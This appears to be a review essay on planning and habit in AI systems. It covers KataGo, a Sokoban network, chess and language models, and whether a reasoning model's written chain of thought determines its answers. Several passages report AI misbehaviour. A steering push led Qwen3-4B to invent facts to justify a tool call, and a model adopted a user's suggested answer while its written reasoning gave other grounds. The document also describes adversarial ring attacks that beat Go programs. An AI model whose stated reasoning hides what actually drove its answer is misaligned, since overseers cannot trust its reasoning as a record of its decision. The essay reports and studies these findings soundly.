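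In these games, KataGo's search compared possible futures and chose the blunder, which its own evaluation favored. No heuristic overrode the planner, so a test that checked only whether KataGo's moves came from planning would have missed the problem.

A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it, without computer help, to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Other people have beaten several other Go programs in the same way.

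KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions where an opponent was setting up the trick. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a retrained network that used only 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of games against the retrained KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move and 17.5 per cent at 100,000. The last figure comes from only 40 games.

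Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retested this defence after KataGo had trained on such positions for longer, and also tested two others. Against KataGo's strongest network from May 2024, a new version of the ring attack won 56 per cent of games even at 65,536 simulations. They also found a different attack that beat a December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations, though it worked less well against more search.

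For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training a new attacker against KataGo. The final KataGo did well against all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender, won 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations, but fewer when the defender searched more. For the third defence, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, but ring attacks beat it too.

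The rings in these attacks differ, but a person can learn one general rule for dealing with them. The networks seem to have learned defences against particular versions. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly responsible, because training only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that would expose their shared mistake. If so, the loop between planning and heuristics can preserve an error because training rarely produces the result that would correct it.

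### Learning when to plan

AlphaZero and KataGo normally search before every move, so they don't have to decide whether planning is worth the time. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) presents a system that does have to decide. It contains a fast *reactive policy*, which turns a situation directly into an action, and a slower planner, which searches a perfect world model for a route to a goal. A third component, the chooser, learns which to use through reinforcement learning.

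The reactive policy consists of four neural networks that learned by imitating the planner on half of the tasks. They do well on those tasks but often badly on the rest. The chooser's inputs are how uncertain these networks are about the next action, how far away the goal is, which option it chose last, and a short history of all three. It can compute these without searching, so it doesn't have to plan to decide whether to plan. The chooser is a working example of Kool and colleagues' suggestion that arbitration may itself be a learned habit.

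If the chooser picks the reactive policy, the system takes one action and then chooses again. If it picks the planner, it also picks a short, medium or long plan, which the system carries out to the end without checking. Each action takes one unit of time, and working out each step of a plan takes another half unit. A ten-step plan therefore takes 15 units, so it saves time only if the reactive policy would need more than 15 actions to get equally far.

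Labiosa and Hanna compared this system with versions that always reacted or always made plans of the same length. The table shows the average total cost per task, so lower numbers are better.

| Task | With the chooser | Always reacting | Best fixed plan length | Share of choices that were reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
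| Moving a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Solving mazes | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Steering around obstacles | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

The chooser did best on all five tasks, though sometimes only narrowly. The last column overstates the reactive policy's role, because a reactive choice covers one action and a plan covers many. In the box-pushing task, the chooser picked the reactive policy 44 per cent of the time and long plans nearly all the rest of the time, so the planner must have supplied most of the actions.

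When Labiosa and Hanna hid the uncertainty score from the chooser, the average cost across the tasks rose from 24.1 to 36.8. Hiding the history raised it to 43.5, probably because the chooser could no longer detect whether the reactive policy was making progress. Raising the cost of planning led to more reactive choices. Adding a little randomness to the effects of actions also raised the reactive share, from about 45 to 70 per cent, mostly in place of long plans. The chooser's behaviour thus reflects both uncertainty, as in Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory, and the time planning takes, as in Keramati's.

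In a final experiment, the reactive policy kept learning. Every time the system used the planner, it stored the planner's actions, and the four networks learned to imitate them. As the networks improved on three of the tasks, their uncertainty fell and the chooser used the planner less and less, until the system relied entirely on the reactive policy.

This looks much like overtraining in rats. The planner is still intact after it has stopped controlling behaviour, as it was in the rats that Coutureau and Killcross studied. Keramati's simulated animals also stopped planning once practice had made planning no longer worth the time.

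But Labiosa and Hanna did not test whether their system had formed a habit of the kind that devaluation experiments measure. That would require changing something after the reactive policy had taken over, such as locking a door that had always been unlocked, while keeping its appearance the same. Even if the planner's world model included the locked door, the networks would still agree on walking through it, so the uncertainty score would stay low. The design therefore suggests that the system would at first walk up to the door, like the driver who heads for the bridge despite knowing it is closed. It might return to planning once the history showed that it was no longer getting closer to the goal.

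The comparison also can't explain why rats form habits. In the AI system, the reactive policy takes over because Labiosa and Hanna discouraged planning and trained the networks to copy the planner. Those conditions are enough to produce the shift, but a rat's brain might produce a similar shift for other reasons. In people, longer practice has mostly failed to produce a shift to habit.

Practice can also move an artificial system toward planning instead of habit. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of robots searching for a hidden target, and weighted planning and model-free control by reliability, much as Lee and colleagues proposed for the brain. The robots moved from exploration toward planning as they gained experience. One likely reason this differs from Labiosa and Hanna's result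 is that the robots had to learn their world model, so their planner improved with practice. Labiosa and Hanna's planner had a perfect model from the start, so only the reactive policy could improve. In the theory of Daw, Niv and Dayan, a rat's planner also has to learn, but it learns early in training.

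## Planners that form inside trained networks

Engineers wrote the search algorithms in AlphaZero and KataGo, so we know those programs plan. A neural network can also learn to plan without a built-in search algorithm or world model. The best-studied example is a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### The game and the network

A Sokoban player moves around a small grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

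Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind designed the network in 2019. It has three layers, and each layer's memory is a stack of 32 grids, called *channels*, with one cell for each square of the board. The network runs through its layers three times before every move and keeps its memory from one move to the next.

The network learns from reward alone, which engineers call model-free training. It gains points for pushing a box onto a target and for finishing the puzzle. It loses points for pushing a box off a target, and a small amount for every step. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks of this kind still do better at Sokoban than MuZero, which has built-in search. The network studied in the paper solved 97.3 per cent of puzzles it had not seen before.

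That success could come from many heuristics. Bush and colleagues therefore set three conditions for saying that the network plans. It has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence.

### Reading and rewriting the plan

To look for plans, Bush and colleagues used *probes*, simple formulas trained to predict one fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step there again, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each probe received only the activity at that square.

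In the middle layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A probe given the square's contents instead of the network's activity scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. The network had therefore computed something about its future moves that the probe could not have computed from the square's contents.

The predictions mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Probes for facts such as "the move due in five steps" worked much less well, so the network seems to store its plan as a map rather than a list of moves.

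The routes also change while the network is working. In one puzzle, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked the player's way to another box. A few passes later, it had replaced this plan with a longer route that avoided the corridor. Bush and colleagues also tried a version of the closed bridge, adding a wall across a planned route after play had begun. In all five examples they show, the network found a way round. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network switched to the better route in three examples and kept the old one in two. They suggest that it may stop searching once it has a complete route. These are examples on handmade boards, so we can't tell from them how often the network switches routes or keeps the old one.

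The arrows might still be a by-product with no effect on the network's behavior. Bush and colleagues tested this on boards where the network normally takes a short route instead of a long one. They added the activity pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar strength.

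| Layer they changed | Player takes the long route | With random patterns | Box takes the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 200 boards of each type were 25 designs in eight orientations, so they were less varied than 200 separate designs would be. The results for random patterns also differed widely from one pattern to another. Still, the gap is large, especially in the third layer. The researchers also marked only the beginning of the long route, so the network had to work out most of it itself.

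### Acting before the plan is finished

Bush and colleagues built another 200 boards designed to induce a mistake. Each has a box near a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a point immediately, but it blocks the corridor and makes the puzzle impossible to solve. The network solved none of these boards. It solved most of them when the researchers first made it stand still for a few steps, each of which gave it three more passes of computation.

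The probes suggest that the bad push came from an unfinished plan, although it looks like a heuristic, "push a box onto a target when you can", overriding a planner. In examples with long corridors, the early plan included the bad push because the network was searching backward from the far end of the corridor and had not yet reached the entrance. In a similar set of boards, the network solved at least half of those with a 2-square corridor without pausing, but needed to pause for three steps to solve at least half of those with a 14-square corridor.

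The network acts before the better response is ready, like the hurried people in Hardwick's experiment, so no heuristic has to override a finished plan. Changing the plan directly could also replace the extra time. When Bush and colleagues changed the network's plan to include a step into the corridor, it could solve boards that it otherwise failed, though this depended on which layer they changed.

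A network can also learn to take more time before acting. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) that a separately trained network of the same design often walked in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gave it extra passes before it had to commit to a push. Training encouraged this behaviour. The network had learned something about when planning is worth the time, as the chooser in Labiosa and Hanna's system did, but without a separate component for that decision.

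### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the weights that produce these plans. The researchers inspected all 96 channels of the network from the 2024 study and identified 59 as *path channels*, which hold the plan. For example, high activity on a square in one of these channels means that a box there will go right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves up to about 50 steps away.

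The network builds a route in four overlapping stages:

1. It activates path channels on squares next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. It extends these beginnings square by square, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and it prefers going straight to turning.
3. When a route hits a wall, the wall produces negative activity. This spreads back along the route and erases it, which lets another route grow.
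4. Where two routes would send a box in different directions from the same square, each inhibits the other until the stronger one remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last two stages by interfering with them. In one puzzle, they changed the activity at a wall from negative to positive, and the network kept its failed route and planned to push the box through the wall. In another, they removed the connections that let two equally good routes inhibit each other, and both routes stayed active.

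The weights that extend a route encode which square each move leads to, so they contain part of a world model. "Model-free" describes only how the network was trained. It predicts where boxes will go and uses those predictions to choose its moves, which is much closer to model-based control than to looking up a cached value.

The same team measured how much the network relies on remembering its plan. At each step, they erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels reduced the number of medium-difficulty puzzles the network solved by 57.6 per cent. The reduction was 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen path channels and 10.5 per cent for the 37 channels outside the plan.

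These are relative reductions, not percentage points. If the network normally solved 80 puzzles out of 100, a 57.6 per cent reduction would leave it solving about 34, not 22. The comparison between the two sets of 37 is the fairest, and it shows that stored plans matter much more than whatever else the network stores.

A rule that responds to the current board needs no memory, so this test would barely affect it. The 10.5 per cent therefore doesn't measure the contribution of heuristics. The network also didn't necessarily use heuristics to solve the puzzles it still solved without remembered plans, because it could have planned afresh at every step.

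### Where arbitration happens

To turn a plan into a move, the network copies the boxes' routes into channels for the player's route. Four other channels pick out the direction planned for the player's current square, and another four spread that direction across the grid. The final part of the network then converts it into a move. When Taufeeque and colleagues changed the last four channels, the network made the intended move 99.7 per cent of the time. Changing the routes instead worked 88.1 per cent of the time.

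Short-range rules can feed into the same output as planning. In the network that Bush and colleagues studied, the final part receives the encoded board as well as the plan, so a rule such as "never push a box into a corner" could influence a move without going through the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues mention that some activity in their network seems to serve rules for selecting moves and avoiding dead ends. Neither team reports a separate arbitrator that compares the planner with these rules, as the reliability signal in Lee's theory would.

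The closest thing to an arbitrator is the mutual inhibition between routes, which favours the route with stronger activity, whatever the cause. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that this involves little comparison of the routes' merits. They gave the network two partly built routes from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer route because its final stretch happened to produce stronger activity. When the long route had three squares left and the short one had two, the network chose the short one. It usually chooses short routes, but apparently only because they connect sooner.

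The planner itself contains heuristics. Fixed rules determine where routes begin, whether they go straight or turn, and which of two equal routes the planner keeps. Small changes that should not matter, such as moving the player by one square, sometimes change the chosen plan in ways Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain. In a network like this, there may be no clear answer to whether the planner or the set of heuristics controls its behavior, because the heuristics partly determine how the planner ranks the options.

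If the network finished planning a route and then moved against it, that would still be clear evidence that something had overridden the plan. Neither study set out to count such moves, and the probes are poorly suited to finding them because Bush and colleagues trained them to predict what the network would actually do. If a rule regularly overrode the plan in some situation, the probes would tend to learn the action the rule produced and miss the overridden plan.

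Path channels might offer a better way to look for rules that override the plan. Researchers could find positions where the routes have settled, compare the planned move with the actual one, and see whether the two differ mostly in particular situations, such as next to a target. They could then disable the suspected rule and check whether the moves match the plan again.

### Looking ahead in chess and verse

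Erik Jenner and colleagues found a more limited kind of planning in *Evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing neural network* (2024). They studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, with its tree search switched off. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could identify the best move two turns ahead 92 per cent of the time. Disturbing the network's activity on the squares involved in these future moves could also change its current move.

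The Leela study used positions chosen because looking ahead should matter in them, so the result doesn't show how often the network looks ahead. It also shows the network following one good line, which is less than comparing several, and Bush and colleagues note that the study did not investigate a broader ability to plan. Unlike the Sokoban network, Leela's network learned from the results of tree search, so some of its look-ahead may be a compressed version of planning that a separate program did earlier.

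Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for planning in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the biology of a large language model* (2025). The model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the second line, its internal activity represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The intended ending evidently shaped the words that led up to it, even though the model wrote out no reasoning.

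This is good evidence that the model can aim at a word several words ahead, but weaker evidence that it contains a planner that compares possible futures. The model may pick the rhyme by learned association and then write toward it, like the journalist with a habitual goal. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind apply only to the prompt the researchers examined, whereas an analysis of a network's weights can apply to every input.

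### The objective behind the plans

Taufeeque and colleagues call their network a planner and also make the stronger claim that it proves learned optimizers that act in an environment exist, because it has an internal search and something like a learned measure of value. Activity in the network spreads from the targets along promising routes and turns negative at obstacles, and the strongest activity determines the choice.

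The claim is reasonable if we accept a looser standard for an objective than the explicit one Hubinger and colleagues set. The network represents targets and blocked routes, but it prefers short routes because the search connects them sooner, not because it stores a number for their length. It therefore has at least part of an objective, but a researcher could not read all of it in any single place.

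Its search does seem to serve one aim, connecting boxes to targets, even where this is useless. When Bush and colleagues tested the network on boards with no player, where it could not affect anything, it still planned routes for the boxes. It also planned successfully on boards with five or six boxes, although it had trained only with four.

That aim is almost exactly what training rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues describe only one difference, which rarely matters: training penalized every step, but the network's activity for a route does not reflect the route's length. We therefore can't learn from this network what happens when a learned planner has the wrong goal, as in the maze with red doors. The same reward shaped both its planner and its short-range rules, so there is usually little reason for them to conflict.

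Sokoban is also unusually favourable to planning. A rash push can ruin a puzzle for good, the rules never change, and the player can see the whole board. The network's design helps too, because its memory has the same layout as the board. To check whether their findings depend on that design, Bush and colleagues trained a more ordinary image-processing network, without repeated passes or memory, on the same game. This network also seemed to form routes and refine them from layer to layer, and changing those routes could redirect it, but its layers still kept the layout of the board until near the end.

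In a simplified Pacman, where ghosts chase the player, the evidence was weaker. Probes for the player's whole future route mostly failed, and only those limited to the next 16 steps worked reasonably well. The network seemed to plan short paths toward a nearby pill or an edible ghost, and it often changed large parts of them. Bush and colleagues did not report altering these plans to see whether the player's moves changed. The Pacman result therefore shows that the network represents some of the player's future path, but not that this representation determines where the player goes.

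## Whether a language model's written reasoning decides what it does

Researchers had to decode the Sokoban network's plans from its internal activity. A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out steps in ordinary words before it answers. If those steps determine the answer, people can follow the model's deliberation by reading them, without decoding its internal activity. But the answer may already be fixed before the model writes anything. The steps would then resemble the reasons people gave for choosing a photograph they had rejected.

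### One network, two ways of answering

Many reasoning models can also answer immediately, without writing any steps. The immediate answer resembles habit because it is quick, and the written reasoning resembles planning because it is slower and often more accurate. However, the same network with the same weights produces both, while in a rat a lesion can remove one of the two controllers and leave the other.

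The network runs once for each *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and every token it writes becomes part of its input for the next run. Written reasoning therefore works more like notes on paper than like a second controller. Later runs can start from a result that an earlier run worked out.

An immediate answer can involve some planning, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked toward a rhyme, and several paragraphs of reasoning may never compare options. Experiments can still test whether the written steps affect the answer. Researchers call reasoning *post-hoc* if the model did not need it to reach its answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term when a model reaches its answer early in the reasoning and works backward from it.

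### Learning when to reason

A language model first learns to predict text, which produces a *base model*. Developers can then use different methods to train it to reason. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own attempts when they reach the right answer. In *distillation*, the model learns to imitate reasoning that another model wrote.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked what this training adds. They compared nine reasoning models with the base models that developers had started from. Four had learned by reinforcement learning and four by distillation. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had learned by imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards. The researchers then tried to rebuild each reasoning model's skill out of its base model:

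1. They recorded the reasoning model's internal activity as it wrote and sorted its sentences into between 5 and 15 kinds. One kind might be checking an intermediate result, and another might be going back to try a different approach.
2. For each kind, they searched for a pattern of activity that made the base model write that kind of step when they added it to the base model's own activity.
3. They let the base model write solutions while the reasoning model read along. Wherever the two models favoured different next tokens, a classifier taken from the reasoning model picked one of the kinds, and the researchers added the matching pattern to the base model.

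In this hybrid, the base model writes the solution and the reasoning model indicates which kind of step to take and when. The researchers measured how much of the reasoning model's advantage it recovered:

share recovered = (hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

For example, one 32-billion-parameter base model solved 69.5 per cent of a set of school maths problems. The reasoning model trained from it by reinforcement learning solved 97.2 per cent. The hybrid solved 95.5 per cent, which closed about 94 per cent of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model. The next table compares three reasoning models trained from this base model.

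| Training | School maths | Competition maths | A second set of competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

Across all sizes, the hybrids recovered about 76 per cent of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11 per cent for distilled models. The 11 per cent figure seems to include QwQ-32B, since the four purely distilled models average about 8.5 per cent.

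Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it could already take, while distillation teaches it new kinds of steps. This makes sense, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already writes at least occasionally, whereas a distilled model learns from text its base model might never have produced.

But the reasoning model contributes more than timing to the hybrid. It reads every token and marks where it would have written something else, and the researchers had also used its choices to find the patterns. Still, a few fixed patterns can't contain much of a solution, and in the reinforcement-learning pairs the researchers added them at only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. In tests on two of these pairs, the full method recovered about 77 per cent of the gap. Choosing the kind of step at random lowered this to 20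 to 28 per cent, and adding meaningless patterns made the hybrid worse than the base model.

On competition maths, the hybrids recovered only about half of the gap for the two largest models, so the method does not explain everything that reinforcement learning adds. The researchers acknowledge that the low figures for distilled models could also mean they failed to find the right patterns. So there is fairly good evidence, at least in maths, that reinforcement learning teaches timing, but weaker evidence that distillation installs new skills.

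Venhoff and colleagues had to build their classifier themselves, so their results don't show that a reasoning model contains a separate part that makes this decision, as the chooser does in Labiosa and Hanna's system.

### Decisions before the first word

Even a model that has learned when to reason may have chosen an action before it starts writing. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) looked for such early decisions in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. In each test the model received a request and a list of tools, such as a weather service, and could either call a tool or reply without one.

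The researchers trained a simple probe to predict this choice from the network's activity just before the first token of reasoning. The probe scored above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its prediction agreed more than 80 per cent of the time with one made at the end of the reasoning, and that later prediction almost always matched what the model did. The decision became harder to read about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, then clear again.

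Even if a probe can predict a model's decision early, the decision is not necessarily settled. If someone asks for the weather and the list of tools includes a weather service, most people could predict the tool call from the request alone. The probe might similarly be detecting facts that will lead to the decision. If the early and late predictions agree in just over 80 per cent of cases, the decision may have changed during the reasoning in nearly a fifth.

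Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether the early signal affects the choice. They took the average difference in early activity between cases with and without a tool call, then added it to the network's activity to encourage a call or subtracted it to discourage one. The table shows how often the strongest version of this change altered the model's decision.

| Model and mode | Benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
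|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, no thinking | When2Call | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, no thinking | BFCL | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, thinking | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, thinking | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Each figure comes from 100 examples. The researchers used a larger push for GLM on BFCL because the model's activity was larger on that benchmark. A push taken from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed the decision, so the effect is specific to tool calls.

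Qwen3-4B was generally easier to shift when it reasoned first, although we might expect deliberation to correct a bad impulse. One likely reason is that the researchers applied the push both while the network read the request and while it wrote. Reasoning gave the push many more tokens to act on, and each altered sentence then became input for the next. The experiment therefore shows that this direction in the network's activity affects the decision, but not that the decision was final before the reasoning began.

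The model's written reasoning often justified the changed decision. In one example, a user asks the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Normally the model's reasoning includes the fact that it can't play music. With the push, the reasoning concludes that the user must want this tool, and the model sets the volume to 100. Two other language models sorted the altered responses by type. On the When2Call benchmark, they agreed on how to classify 58 responses in which the push led Qwen3-4B to call a tool. They classified 53 of these as inventing facts, settings or wishes to support the call. Both had been given the direction of the push, which may have influenced their classifications. When the push prevented a call, the more common result on that benchmark was long and hesitant reasoning.

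Inventing a reason could be a by-product of the changed decision, or it could be how the push changed the decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) offers some evidence on this from five small models trained to follow instructions but not specially trained to reason. The models wrote out their steps and then answered yes-or-no questions. The table gives the results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, with the probe applied to its activity just before the steps began.

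| Task | Correct without steps | Correct with steps | Probe score before the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The final answer was easiest to read in advance where the steps didn't affect accuracy and hardest where they improved it most.

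Cox and colleagues also pushed these models toward the wrong answer. Some responses contained an invented false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A large share had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. Others had correct premises and a conclusion that contradicted them. In one, the model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then answered that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. In cases like this, the written argument can't have produced the answer. But the push was still active when the model wrote its answer, so it may have altered those last few tokens directly.

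A simpler experiment shows that an early answer can still change. When the researchers replaced the written steps with an ellipsis, at most 20 per cent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they inserted steps that pointed to the wrong answer, the models changed 52 to 78 per cent of their answers about anachronisms. So the models did not need written steps to spot an anachronism, but misleading steps in their own text often overrode the immediate answer, to use the term applied to brains.

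It is less clear how far this applies to models trained to reason. When Cox and colleagues repeated the work on one such model, GPT-OSS-20B, the early answer was much harder to read on every task except anachronisms, and pushing the model hardly ever changed its answer. They suspect that such models work out more of the answer in the text. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues left this model out of their own pushing experiments because its architecture requires a different technique, so the failure to shift it may be due more to the method than to the model.

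*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that models encode answers before they write their reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports an exception in a model that has to decide whether to intervene or hold back. When the model was about to reason, a probe predicted its decision with a score of only 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 for a prediction from the text alone. The decision stayed hard to predict until near the end of the reasoning. When the same model had to answer at once, a probe at the same point in the prompt scored 0.997. At least in this case, the model does not seem to have made its decision before writing its reasoning. Comparing the probe with the text-only prediction also helps to rule out that the probe merely picks up what the request makes obvious.

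### Where the writing does the work

On some problems, a model needs its written steps. Liu and colleagues chose three kinds of puzzle, including working out calendar dates, on which Qwen3-4B was right less than 20 per cent of the time without written reasoning and more than 90 per cent of the time with it. The model can't have had most of these answers before it started writing.

They also propose a measure of how necessary the reasoning is for a single answer. If the model gives the answer probability p after its reasoning and q without any, then

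necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.01, the result is about 0.96, which correctly indicates that the reasoning was needed. But if p is 0.999 and q is 0.99, the result is still 0.82, although the model would almost always have given the same answer without the reasoning. The measure is therefore safest to use alongside the two probabilities.

Even when a model needs to write before it answers, the particular words may not matter. Each extra token gives the network another run, and researchers have trained models that keep their accuracy while writing meaningless filler. To test whether the content matters, Liu and colleagues also replace the reasoning with text of the same length about a different puzzle and check whether the probability of the answer falls.

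Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked the answer as it formed in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They stopped the reasoning at various points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways: by reading it from the network's activity with a probe, by making the model answer at once, and by having another language model infer it from the text so far.

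On general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, the probe and the forced answer were often right from the start, while the reader of the text could tell the answer only later. According to the probe, DeepSeek-R1 was over 90 per cent confident of one answer, a history term, before it began reasoning, but it then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods were much less accurate at the start and improved as the reasoning went on. A probe can miss an answer the model already has, but forcing the model to answer does not require a probe and gave a similar result.

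The contrast between general-knowledge and science questions was sharper in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS-120B. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the reader of the text improved as the reasoning got longer. A difference near 0 means that they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's reasoning on hard questions may also have come after it had settled on an answer.

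Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. When the researchers gave the general-knowledge questions to smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the final answer took longer to appear. In the smallest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

Some signs of hesitation in the text seem to reflect real uncertainty. Reconsidering, backtracking and sudden realizations were about twice as common per step in responses where the probe was not highly confident throughout. But they did not reliably occur near changes in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't use the word "wait" to find where the model changed its answer.

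Probes show when an answer becomes readable from a model's activations, but not whether the written reasoning produced it. To test this, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer.

| Model | School maths | General knowledge | Harder reasoning tasks |
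|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The first column involves altered numbers or operations, and the other two mostly involve altered statements, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. A closer comparison used the same kind of numerical error in two kinds of arithmetic. Gemma ended with a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on the school problems and 64.5 per cent on harder multi-step calculations. Human checkers also found that the automatic scoring had overcounted errors on the harder reasoning tasks, but the error rate on those tasks was still higher than for general knowledge.

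The third model, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, shows why a low rate is ambiguous. A model may reach the right answer because it ignores its written reasoning or because it reads that reasoning carefully enough to catch the mistake. By one classification, this model corrected itself more often than the other two, but the classification varied greatly with the wording of the instructions given to the judge.

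A high rate is ambiguous too. Among the general-knowledge subjects, Gemma followed the error least often in high-school psychology (7.5 per cent) and most often in questions about global facts (53.7 per cent). Nobody can derive a world statistic by reasoning step by step, so the model probably followed the false statement because it had only a weak answer of its own, not because writing had helped it find an answer.

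*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) separates these two kinds of difficulty more directly. A user says "I think the answer is X", and the model either keeps its own answer or adopts the user's. At the last stage of its training, the open model Tulu adopted the user's answer on 90 per cent of arithmetic questions when it answered at once, but on only 1 per cent when it reasoned first. On knowledge questions, reasoning reduced the rate only from 96 per cent to 65. The model could answer all of these questions correctly in both modes without a suggestion. In 109 cases where this model or a similar one adopted the user's answer to a knowledge question after reasoning, a keyword search found no mention of the suggestion. The suggestion had often determined the answer, but the written reasoning gave other grounds for it.

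These experiments suggest that written reasoning matters most when a model can't reach the answer before it starts writing but can build it from smaller steps. If the model already has a strong answer, the text mostly follows from that answer. If it has a weak answer and can't work out a better one, the text may amplify whatever first pushed it toward that answer.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) suggests that training also makes a difference. The study removed one step at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. For most general-purpose models, the answer depended on fewer than 18 per cent of the steps. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figure was between 74 and 88 per cent on five of six tasks. A model might recover a missing step from the ones around it, so the lower figure does not mean the whole chain was useless.

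### Who sets the effort

Reasoning helps with some questions and not others, so something has to determine how much of it a model does. Often the user chooses this with a setting. Qwen3-4B has a thinking mode and a no-thinking mode, and GPT-OSS-20B can reason at different levels of effort. The setting applies to every question, whether or not the question needs reasoning.

A developer can also use a *router* to choose which model handles each request. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, released in August 2025, describes a router that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The choice depends on how complex the request is and whether the user has asked for careful thought, and the router is trained partly on which responses users prefer. Like Labiosa and Hanna's chooser, it can choose without first solving the problem.

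Some models determine how much they reason. Anthropic introduced a setting with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 in which the model determines whether a request needs extended reasoning. The user can still choose among four levels of effort, which make the model more or less likely to reason at length. In this setting, the same network answers the question and determines how much to reason about it, so there is no separate arbiter to examine.

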